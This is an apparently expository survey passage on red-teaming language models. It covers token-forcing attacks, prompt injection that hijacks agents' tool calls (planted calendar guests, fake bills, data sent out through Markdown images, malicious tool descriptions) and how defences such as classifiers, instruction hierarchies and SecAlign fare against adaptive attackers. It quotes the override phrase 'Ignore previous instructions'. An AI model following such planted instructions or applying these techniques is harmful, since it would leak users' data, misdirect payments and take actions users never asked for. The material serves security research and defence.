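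The main test was on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. The prompts were 20 tokens long, and the researchers spent at most $1 on each of the 574 strings. They succeeded on 79.6% for up to 10 cents per string, and on 86.0% for up to 20 cents. The whole run cost $80.

Even on a closed model, the easiest way to get an exact text was to put it in the prompt, and this accounted for much of the attack's success. Each search started from a prompt that repeated the target as many times as would fit, and for 161 strings (28%), that prompt worked without any search. When the researchers started from random tokens instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

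The length of the target also mattered, probably for the same reason. GCQ succeeded on 97.9% of strings of up to 20 tokens, which fit inside the prompt, and much less often on longer ones. The researchers reran the 39 longer strings that had failed, using 40-token prompts and a budget of $2 each. All of them succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents. The longer prompt had room for a full copy of the target and also gave the search more tokens to vary, so it's unclear from this experiment which of these made the difference. Copying seems more likely, because the search did poorly from random starting points.

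GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct gave slightly different probabilities from run to run, even at temperature 0. When the researchers ran their successful prompts once more, 519 of them, about 90%, produced the exact string again. The other 10% would matter little to an attacker who needs the text only once.

### When the provider withholds them

GCQ needs token probabilities. PAIR and TAP can break refusals using only the model's text replies, but those replies provide almost no information to guide a search for an exact string.

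OpenAI has made the probabilities harder to get. In about September 2023 it stopped reporting them for text that customers supplied themselves, which had been the direct way to score a target. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed them from two other features, one that returned the five most likely next tokens and one that let customers raise the probability of a token they chose. They had to do this separately for each token of the target, so the cost rose faster than the target's length. In March 2024 OpenAI changed how the two features interacted, and the method stopped working. A slower method still worked in May 2024 but cost much more.

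*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 some providers still gave probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but OpenAI gave them only for the 20 most likely tokens and others gave none. A short list is little help to an attacker who wants a token the model would almost never write.

Labunets and colleagues found another source of the same information. Several companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on examples of prompts and desired replies. The service reports the training loss, which measures how far the model was from producing each desired reply. If the training hardly changes the model, the reported loss is close to the token-forcing loss that a search needs. The reported values were noisy. Google's service also shuffled the examples, so the researchers had to work out which value belonged to which prompt.

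With this signal, they achieved success rates between 65% and 82% against Google's Gemini models on a public set of prompt injection tests. Each attack placed about 40 optimised tokens around a plainly written instruction. In one example, the instruction was a code comment saying to give "10" as the program's output. Without the optimised tokens, Gemini's reply sometimes included a warning that the comment was overriding the real calculation. The researchers wanted the false answer without this warning, which is a stricter target than getting the number 10 somewhere in the reply. The attacks also transferred fairly well between Gemini models, much as the Qwen suffixes did between Qwen models.

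The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024. In April 2025 Google restricted the settings that made it possible, so customers could no longer make the training steps extremely small or train on fewer than four examples at a time. Both limits also take some control away from ordinary developers. Other companies' fine-tuning services offered similar control when the paper came out.

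## How agents are made to issue an attacker's tool call

Most attackers can get an agent to issue a tool call by asking for it in ordinary language and spelling out only the values that matter, such as an address. This works because the agent's input already includes instructions for writing calls. Some early attacks instead tried to make the model write the entire call exactly, because calls have a strict format and one wrong character in an address sends a message to a stranger or to nobody.

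### From a planted line to a calendar invitation

Take an invented case. A user asks an agent to find the latest email about the book club and put the next meeting in the calendar. Another member of the club has added a line to that email, stating that the guest list should include visitor@example.org. If the attack works, it goes like this:

1. The agent writes a call to the email tool, with "book club" as the search term.
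2. The software runs the search and adds the email, including the planted line, to the model's input.
3. The model writes a call to the calendar tool, with a title, a start time and a list of attendees that includes the stranger's address.
4. The software finds that the call fits the schema, creates the event and sends the invitations.

| Part of the call | Where the model gets it | Does the attacker fix it? |
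|---|---|---|
| Tool name, field names, JSON punctuation | The developer's tool definitions and the model's training | No |
| Title and start time | The rest of the email | No |
| The decision to invite one more person | The planted line | Yes |
| visitor@example.org | The planted line, character for character | Yes |

The attacker didn't have to write any JSON or know the calendar tool's name. If the attacker had wanted to cancel an existing meeting, the agent could also have looked up its identifier. Hofer and colleagues point out that an agent's input usually already contains the calling conventions and the state of the environment, so the injection only has to steer the model into using them.

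The chance of success is therefore roughly a product of two factors:

P(attacker's call) ≈ P(agent follows the planted line) × P(values correct | agent follows it)

For a capable model, the second factor is close to one because the model is copying, so the attacker's main difficulty is the first factor. Verbatim control would make the attack harder and gain the attacker nothing here.

### Forcing the whole call with an image

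Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, used gradients to alter an image so that LLaMA Adapter, an open model that accepts pictures, would answer the user's question normally and then add a fixed tool call. The users asked ordinary questions unrelated to the tool, so the image alone had to cause the call.

Chat software usually hides tool calls from the user, so a well-formed call would leave the conversation looking normal. A malformed call would appear as stray text and might reveal the attack. The researchers scored whether each call was well formed and whether it matched the target exactly. They used three different images to produce each call. The table gives the range of scores across the images, for questions about the image and for unrelated questions.

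| Target call | Well formed, picture questions | Exact, picture questions | Exact, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a short greeting to one address | 92–100% | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Send a message containing a link | 86–100% | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a ticket, using a long JSON request | 0–46% | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Copy the conversation into a web address | 0–34% | 0–10% | 0–8% |

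Success fell as the calls grew longer and less like ordinary language, and it dropped almost to zero when the call had to include the user's own words. One image in the third row produced a well-formed call 86% of the time but never the exact one. Software would have executed those calls despite their errors. The scores don't show whether the errors were minor, such as a changed word in the message, or would have ruined the attack, as a changed character in the link would.

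These figures are also favourable. The researchers had the model's weights, and they ran each optimisation three times and kept the best result because some runs failed completely while others were nearly perfect. They didn't test whether the images worked on other models.

### Optimising everything except the instruction

In March 2024, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, divided a prompt injection into two parts. The payload is the instruction the attacker wants carried out, in plain language. The execution trigger is the text around it that gets the model to treat the payload as an instruction and not as material to process. "Ignore previous instructions" is the best-known handwritten trigger. They searched for better ones, with this goal for every payload and every surrounding prompt:

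output(prompt containing trigger + payload) = output(payload alone)

In one example, a user asks Mistral-7B, a small open model, to translate a passage about the mandolin into French. The passage contains an instruction to persuade the user to log in to a bank account at a certain web address. This instruction is halfway through the passage, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 5 after. The model abandons the translation and recommends the link.

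The model copied the address from the payload, not from the 20 optimised tokens, so an attacker could change the address without running a new search. That is impossible when the optimised string itself has to produce the address. Pasquini and colleagues report success rates of about 95% on recent open models such as Llama 3, and improvements of 200% to 500% over handwritten triggers. The optimised strings often resembled chat template markers or the symbols that mark comments in code. This fits later evidence that models distinguish instructions from data partly by such surface features.

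The researchers could also make triggers that survive a common preprocessing step, in which software splits documents into chunks and passes on only those most relevant to the user's question. However, all of this work was on text replies, not tool calls.

### Sending a conversation to a chosen address

The team behind the 2023 image attacks had failed to make a model copy part of a conversation into a web address. Several of its members tried again in *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which attacked chat products that display images. When a reply contains the address of an image in Markdown, a simple formatting language, the user's browser fetches the image automatically and sends anything written into the address to the server's owner. The researchers' image was a single transparent pixel, so a user of LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, saw an empty reply while the names and contact details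 from the conversation went to the researchers' server.

The attacker fixes the domain and the format, and the model fills in the rest from the conversation. To reflect this, Fu and colleagues added a second term to the token-forcing loss:

L = L(whole call) + λ × L(opening of the call)

The opening, which includes the attacker's domain, is the same in every conversation, and λ sets how much extra weight it gets. A mistake in the opening loses all the stolen data, while a mistake later in the address loses only a word or two of it.

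The search almost never succeeded when it started from a row of exclamation marks, as GCG searches often do. The researchers instead started from a plain description of what they wanted, broken up with punctuation, which already partly worked on some of the models. They then had the search replace the description's words with tokens that people couldn't read, for instance by banning English words. The table shows how often each kind of prompt produced a well-formed call to the attacker's address, over 100 new conversations with three trials each.

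| Model and tool | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B), image | 86% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), browser | 72% | 79–82% |
| GLM-4 (9B), browser, data in the path | 64% | 87% |
| GLM-4 (9B), browser, data in a query | 32% | 92% |
| GLM-4 (9B), image | 0% | 84–90% |

On Mistral Nemo and Llama, plain handwritten prompts worked nearly as well as the optimised ones. The big gains from optimisation were all on GLM-4, and a better handwritten prompt might have closed some of that gap, since the researchers compared only one per tool. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the data stolen from Mistral Nemo. It found that the data captured something important in about 84% of cases with the optimised prompts, compared with 38% with the handwritten prompt, though the researchers considered this judge unreliable.

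They then tried the optimised prompts on the commercial products, without access to the weights. LeChat produced a well-formed call in 85% of 98 conversations and ChatGLM, a chatbot built on GLM-4, in 99%. Of the words that reached the server, 70% came from the conversation for LeChat and 63% for ChatGLM. This is a mild test of transfer, because the products probably ran close relatives of the open models used in the search. The prompts also arrived as the user's own message, which should make the model more likely to follow them than a line in an email, though it takes some deception to get a user to paste in an unreadable prompt.

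In *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, Willison (2024) reports that Mistral has since fixed the flaw by restricting Markdown images. The fix didn't require LeChat to recognise the attack.

An attacker who supplies one of the agent's tools may not need to force the model to output an address. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues built a tool whose description says it prepares input for a popular YouTube search tool. Agents call it first and pass it the user's query, which the tool can send to its owner or replace with a different search. In tests on 66 real tools from two widely used libraries, malicious tools could get agents to call them before or after at least 75% of the real ones. The malicious tool does roughly what its description says, so each call looks like a sensible step in the user's task.

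### Aiming at a promise instead of the call

Hofer and colleagues tested whether automated attacks could redirect agents' tool calls. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments that checks results with code and hides each injection inside realistic material, such as the body of an email. They chose five user tasks and four attacker tasks in each of four settings (office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging), giving 80 pairs.

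The researchers adapted GCG by placing 15 optimised tokens before a plainly written instruction and 15 after it. They compared two target texts for the search, the exact JSON call and a sentence in which the agent promises to act, such as "I will delete all files in the directory". On a reduced set of cases with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, targeting the promise led to the attacker's action in about 13% of trials, compared with about 5% for targeting the call. The gap was smaller for the share of cases in which an attack succeeded at least once, which was about 35% with the promise and 30% with the call.

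The promise works for the same reason that an agreeing opening works in a jailbreak. JSON, by contrast, takes many tokens and breaks easily. The program still checked for the exact recipient or file, but the search didn't have to force these because the model could copy them from the instruction.

Models don't always follow through on such commitments. In TAP, the other main attack, one model rewrites the injection and another, the judge, scores it. The judge gave high scores even when the target model had only stated a commitment or taken a first step. On Qwen3-4B, only 52% of the attacks that the judge marked as successful had changed anything in the simulated world.

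### Readable injections beat optimised strings

TAP, whose injections are ordinary sentences, succeeded about twice as often as GCG on Qwen3-4B. The table shows the share of trials in which the program confirmed the attacker's action. "Reusable" attacks keep the same wording for many tasks and change only the attacker's goal.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, made for one pair | 23.0% | Under 1%, transferred from open models |
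| GCG, reusable | 24.1% | Under 1%, transferred from open models |
| TAP, made for one pair | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, reusable | 45.2% | 4.7% |

A bare instruction, with no added persuasion, worked on Qwen3-4B in about 25% of Slack trials and 20% of banking trials, but almost never in the office and travel settings. So even a small model often doesn't follow such an instruction, but when it does, an attacker can get specific values into a tool call without any search.

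Gradients hardly helped GCG find successful attacks. Hofer and colleagues ran a version that proposed random token swaps and kept whichever lowered the loss most. In the Slack and office settings, it succeeded in about 33% of trials, compared with 25% for the version with gradients. It also succeeded at least once on more of the pairs (67% against 50%). The position of the tokens mattered more than the gradients. In the office setting, the attack worked about 14% of the time with tokens on both sides of the instruction, 8% with all of them in front, and 3% with all of them behind.

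Reusable attacks suit an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask. The researchers developed theirs on 18 pairs, none from the travel setting. On Qwen3-4B, the TAP template worked almost as well on travel tasks as on the tasks it was developed on, but on GPT-5 it never worked on travel tasks.

Success also depended heavily on the quality of the model that wrote the attack, especially for reusable attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote the reusable attacks instead of GPT-5, their success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. Some attempts failed because the attacking model refused to help. Occasionally it even wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the instructions that followed.

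The reusable template's 30% success rate on GPT-5 counts every pair on which it worked at least once in 24 trials (four versions of the attack, each run six times). On those pairs, it worked in about 4 of the 24 trials on average. Injections tailored to one pair worked on only about 14% of the pairs, but succeeded in about 8 of 24 trials on those. An attacker who can plant several versions in many places would therefore prefer the template, while an attacker with a single target would prefer a tailored injection.

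### What gets past a stronger model

A fake system alert or a claim of administrator authority often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such text and continued the user's task. It also tended to ask the user for more details before acting, even when the injection told it not to. This stopped many attacks because the attacker wasn't there to answer.

The injections that did succeed on GPT-5 fit the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to deal with a bill, and the planted text contained plausible payment details with the attacker's account number as the beneficiary. GPT-5 remarked that the number looked nonstandard and asked for confirmation, but still included it in its plan. In another, the planted text presented deleting a file as a necessary step before creating the event the user wanted.

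The bill is an example of almost pure value-level control. The attacker chose the account number, but the bill doesn't need to override the user's instructions, because paying it already requires the agent to copy that number. A model trained to ignore suspicious instructions may find none in such a document.

Optimised strings mostly worked only within their own model family. The researchers took 20 pairs on which GCG had already succeeded against Qwen3-4B and tried the same strings on other models.

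| Target | Made for one pair | Reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Since the researchers selected pairs on which the strings had worked, an attacker starting from scratch would do worse than these figures.

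### 464 people against 13 models

People may be better than automated search at finding such attacks, or there may just be more people trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with help from AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

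In the 41 scenarios, agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and has to make the agent mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read. In most scenarios a program checked the agent's calls, and a second judge checked that the agent's final message gave the user no hint of what had happened.

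Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios included in the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Across all models, attacks succeeded on 4.8% of attempts in the tool-calling scenarios, 3.1% in those with a screen and 2.5% in coding. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real agents, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely.

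More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the relationship was too weak to be statistically reliable. Hofer and colleagues compared two small open models and suggested the opposite, that models which follow instructions better are easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for instance, scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

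### Rules that favour the attacker

Participants had several advantages over a real attacker. They saw the agent's whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which call they had to produce, including its arguments. In the email scenario, they knew the identifier of the message to be marked as read, which an outsider would have to discover or leave the agent to find. They could also see the agent's response and revise their text before submitting it for judging. The organisers asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, and they disabled reasoning on most of the models to make the comparison fair to models without it. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

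Participants also had to hide the harmful action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but this requirement cut the success rate to little more than half of that. Many attempts were also rough drafts. Participants submitted only about 68,000 of the 272,000 for judging, and one in eight of those succeeded. The published rates are averages over all attempts by people of mixed skill, many of them presumably beginners, so a skilled attacker who reuses a text that has already worked should do considerably better.

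One participant wrote a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and changed little more than a sentence or a few words between targets. The 63 successful variants covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and 9 models. Such a template functions as an execution trigger, and the changed words specify the tool call the attacker wants.

### Readable attacks that transfer

The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The results differ sharply from those for optimised strings. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks don't reliably work again even on the model they first beat, and on some of the more robust models they did so only about half the time. Many of these attacks therefore worked about as often on other models as they did when repeated on the original one.

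Attacks transferred poorly from easier targets to more robust ones. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model and one of the easier targets, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on weaker models. The organisers seem to have published the 95 Qwen attacks mentioned earlier because those attacks failed on every closed model and were therefore safe to release, so their failures are weak evidence of how well readable attacks transfer in general.

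Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which beat a robust model exploit something basic in how language models follow instructions. Easy scenarios may explain part of why these attacks also work on other models. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 scenarios, which may have been the easiest to attack on any model. Comparing attacks from different source models on the same scenarios would help distinguish the two explanations.

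Writing out the harmful tool call in the planted text was one of the strategies that transferred best. Together with fake formatting and fake conversation turns, it worked in about 30% of reruns. This is as close as most attackers come to verbatim forcing. It needs no search, because the model only has to copy the call.

All these rates are for models released by early 2026, and newer models may do better or worse. When the organisers ran the same attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody had written those attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, so attackers who could practise on it would probably succeed more often.

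## Training and filtering against each kind of attack

Any defence that trains a model or filters its text needs a signal that distinguishes attacks from ordinary use. Defences against refusal-breaking usually use harmful content as that signal. A forced output often looks normal, so defences against it mostly rely on where an instruction came from.

| Defence | Signal | Against refusal-breaking | Against output forcing |
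|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper refusal training, circuit breakers | Harmful content in the model's own reply | Yes | Only if the forced text is harmful |
| Harm classifiers | Harmful content in the prompt or reply | Yes | Only if the forced text is harmful |
| Ranking sources of instruction | Whose message it is | If the developer has written a rule | Yes, if the instruction comes from a lower-ranked source |
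| Ignoring commands in data | Which channel the text arrived in | No | Yes, if a third party planted the command |
| Filters for improbable text | Strings that people rarely write | Only against optimised strings | Only against optimised strings |
| Voting over altered copies | Attacks that stop working after small changes | Mostly against optimised strings | Very little |

The last two columns show what each defence can do in principle. Most do much less against an attacker who knows about them.

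### Refusals that last beyond the first words

Refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, so an attacker who forces a different opening often gets the rest of a harmful answer. People don't naturally write replies that begin with harmful text and then break off into a refusal, so Qi and colleagues trained a model on artificial ones. The model learns to refuse partway through an answer, which makes a forced opening less useful.

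Circuit breakers are a training method from 2024. Developers compare the internal activations of the model they are training with those of an untouched copy, and penalise any similarity on harmful text and any difference on harmless text. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations diverge from the copy's and the text usually becomes incoherent.

Both methods might stop an attacker from forcing a model to write an obscenity, but they don't stop the attacker from forcing a string of digits, a new web address or a calendar invitation, because developers have no reason to train a model against writing those.

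### Screening for harmful content

Anthropic adds separate classifiers around the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. They used these examples to train one classifier that checks the prompt and another that scores the reply after every token, so the software can cut off an answer partway.

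They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got past the classifiers and got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

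A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points compared with the unguarded model, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It was not tested in the thousands of hours of human attacks, which were all on the prototype.

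*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past that design. Attackers can scatter fragments of a request through harmless material, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble them. They can also ask for the answer in code words that make sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that checks the reply together with the prompt.

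This took more compute, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it that passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the lighter check is a probe on the model's activations, which adds almost no compute because the model has already produced them. The table counts methods that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

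| System | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Methods found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retuned | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a cheaper first check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| With a probe as the first check | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such methods on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

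An occasional leak matters less when the attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a project with several independent steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting full details for each. With ten steps, the chance of getting full details for all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attack that forces a payment, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

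### Why an ordinary payment passes

Suppose a banking agent writes a call that pays $480 to an account. The account could belong to the user's plumber, or an attacker could have put its number in a fake bill. The text of the call could be identical in both cases, so a classifier that receives only the call must give both the same score. A threshold strict enough to block the theft would also block the legitimate payment.

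Giving the classifier the whole conversation helps only if the conversation contains evidence of the attack, such as a planted line telling the agent to ignore its user. A fraudster's account number on a plumber's bill is not evidence of an attack by itself, because genuine bills have account numbers too. To detect the fraud, the classifier needs a source outside the conversation, such as a list of approved payees, that shows which account the plumber really uses.

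Several companies sell or publish prompt injection detectors, which look for text that reads like a planted command. These can catch some attacks that a harm classifier misses, but they have the same trouble with the bill.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's system message first, then the user's message, then tool results. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. When the instructions were compatible, they trained it to follow both. For example, they split "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to write the whole poem. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict.

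Resistance to attacks that extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training data contained none. Ranking messages by trust may not explain the improvement on jailbreaks because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers put them in the system message, the most trusted position. The model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack, which would also explain why it became worse at answering harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks.

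OpenAI has since added a separate level for developers, below its own system messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking in terms of sets of outputs. Let B be the outputs that the higher-ranked messages allow, and C the outputs that satisfy the next message down:

- If B and C overlap, the model should choose from the overlap.
- If they don't, the model should ignore the lower message and choose from B.

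Taken literally, this rule allows the planted calendar line from the previous section. The user asked for a calendar entry, the email contains an instruction to add one more guest, and a single call can do both. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model ignore all instructions in tool results, but then it also ignores harmless ones, such as the steps in a manual that the user wants the agent to follow. Neither version covers the fake bill, which supplies a value but contains no instruction.

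Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN or always writing valid JSON. At each step, an attacking model tested and revised messages against the current version of GPT-5-Mini until it had a strong one, and the researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on that message. They left out jailbreaks because a program can't check them reliably. Aiming for a narrow target therefore puts attackers at a disadvantage, because developers can check for it automatically and train against it on a large scale.

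The training still helped with refusals. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model resisted 100% of an internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%, but on a public set its resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. It also became slightly less useful in ordinary conversation, where its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

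*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and builds the severity of each violation into the training. All these schemes depend on the surrounding software labelling each message correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged label. Better ranking could therefore make a forged label more useful to an attacker.

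### Ignoring commands in marked data

StruQ, a method from 2024, uses reserved markers to divide the prompt into a channel for instructions and a channel for data, and software removes any copies of the markers from the data. Developers then train the model on examples in which the data contains a planted command and the correct reply ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies, one that obeys the user and one that obeys the planted command, to make the first more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign applies this approach to Meta's Llama 3 models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

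Meta SecAlign resists ready-made attacks well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the standard attack from AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces described earlier. It succeeded 35% of the time on the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 5% of the time on Meta SecAlign. Meta SecAlign also completed more of the users' tasks, 73% compared with 57%. Stronger attacks succeed much more often. The algorithms in *Claudini* beat Meta SecAlign in all 50 test cases, and all 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, including Meta SecAlign, proved vulnerable.

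### When the attacker is the user

These methods are designed for hostile text that arrives in the data channel. A jailbreaker types into the instruction channel, so the model has no planted command to ignore.

Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's offers some protection. It suits the imaginary car dealership, whose system prompt forbids refunds and whose customer demands one. It doesn't help when a user's request breaks no written rule. It also doesn't help against the *Imprompter* attack, because a prompt the user pastes in has the user's full authority.

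### Filters for odd strings

Optimised strings look strange, and a language model can measure how strange. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pn) / n)

Here p1 to pn are the probabilities the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. Suppose 200 tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 22,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only 38, so a filter has to check short stretches separately. Such a filter will also flag some computer code, serial numbers and rare languages. An attacker who knows about the filter can add a penalty for improbable text to the search, or write in plain English.

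*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses another weakness of GCG's suffixes. Changing 10% of the characters in the suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2 could bring the success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether each reply is a jailbreak, takes a majority vote and returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

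Take a 100-character prompt whose last 50 characters are an optimised suffix, and suppose that the suffix fails once three of its characters change. SmoothLLM changes ten characters at random. Five of these fall in the suffix on average, and the chance that no more than two do is 4.6%. With five copies, the attack has to survive in at least three:

10 × 0.046³ × 0.954² + 5 × 0.046⁴ × 0.954 + 0.046⁵ ≈ 0.0009

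The suffix attack now works about once in 1,100 tries. But the vote can make an attack more reliable if the attacker replaces the suffix with a readable 50-character sentence that persuades the model. Five typing errors rarely hide a sentence's meaning, and if the model still has a 90% chance of complying with each altered copy, it complies with a majority of them 99% of the time.

Exact values are more easily damaged than the sentence around them. If the sentence asks the agent to invite visitor@example.org, only about 11% of the copies keep all 19 characters of the address. But SmoothLLM would damage the user's own addresses just as often, so it is poorly suited to agents. Its vote also depends on a test for harmful replies, which would classify a calendar invitation as harmless no matter who receives it.

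Robey and colleagues report near-zero success rates for two other suffix attacks and a modest loss of quality on ordinary tasks. Each extra copy of the prompt also requires another run of the model.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers had tested most published defences either on fixed collections of old attacks or with weak searches that weren't tailored to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested twelve of these defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Two were meant to stop jailbreaks and ten to stop prompt injection.

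All their methods repeatedly propose attacks, score the results and use the best attempts to propose better ones. One method used gradients, as GCG does. In another, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, giving it five tries per session and a score after each. A third had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per target. They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

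| Defence | How it works | Meant to stop | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts activations on harmful text | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Injection | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Injection | 95% or more |
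| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | Injection | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | As above | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect planted commands | Injection | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | As above | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data stops a model from repeating a secret word | Injection | Beaten in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | Injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

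The published examples are readable, so a perplexity filter or SmoothLLM probably wouldn't have stopped them. One attack on RPO presented the request as research for a spy thriller. An attack that got past the Protect AI detector described deleting a file as company policy for calendar changes. The text planted to beat MELON included an instruction for any system only summarising the file to disregard the commands, so the second run looked innocent.

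The test of StruQ was the closest to output forcing, since the defended model had to produce a fixed word. The attacking model's prompt imitated a system message requiring the reply to start with that word. When the attacking model could also choose the target text, it learned to repeat a string many times until the defended model echoed it. Nasr and colleagues treated this as a flaw in their scoring, but the same copying makes exact text easy to force elsewhere.

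The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such figures mean little, and that defences with near-zero rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5 Mini. With no added defence, it resisted all of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, so even a useless filter added to it could have received a perfect score on the standard test. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time.

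Some defences did make attacks harder. The search needed a median of 37 queries to find its first success against Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 against the ordinary Llama. In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

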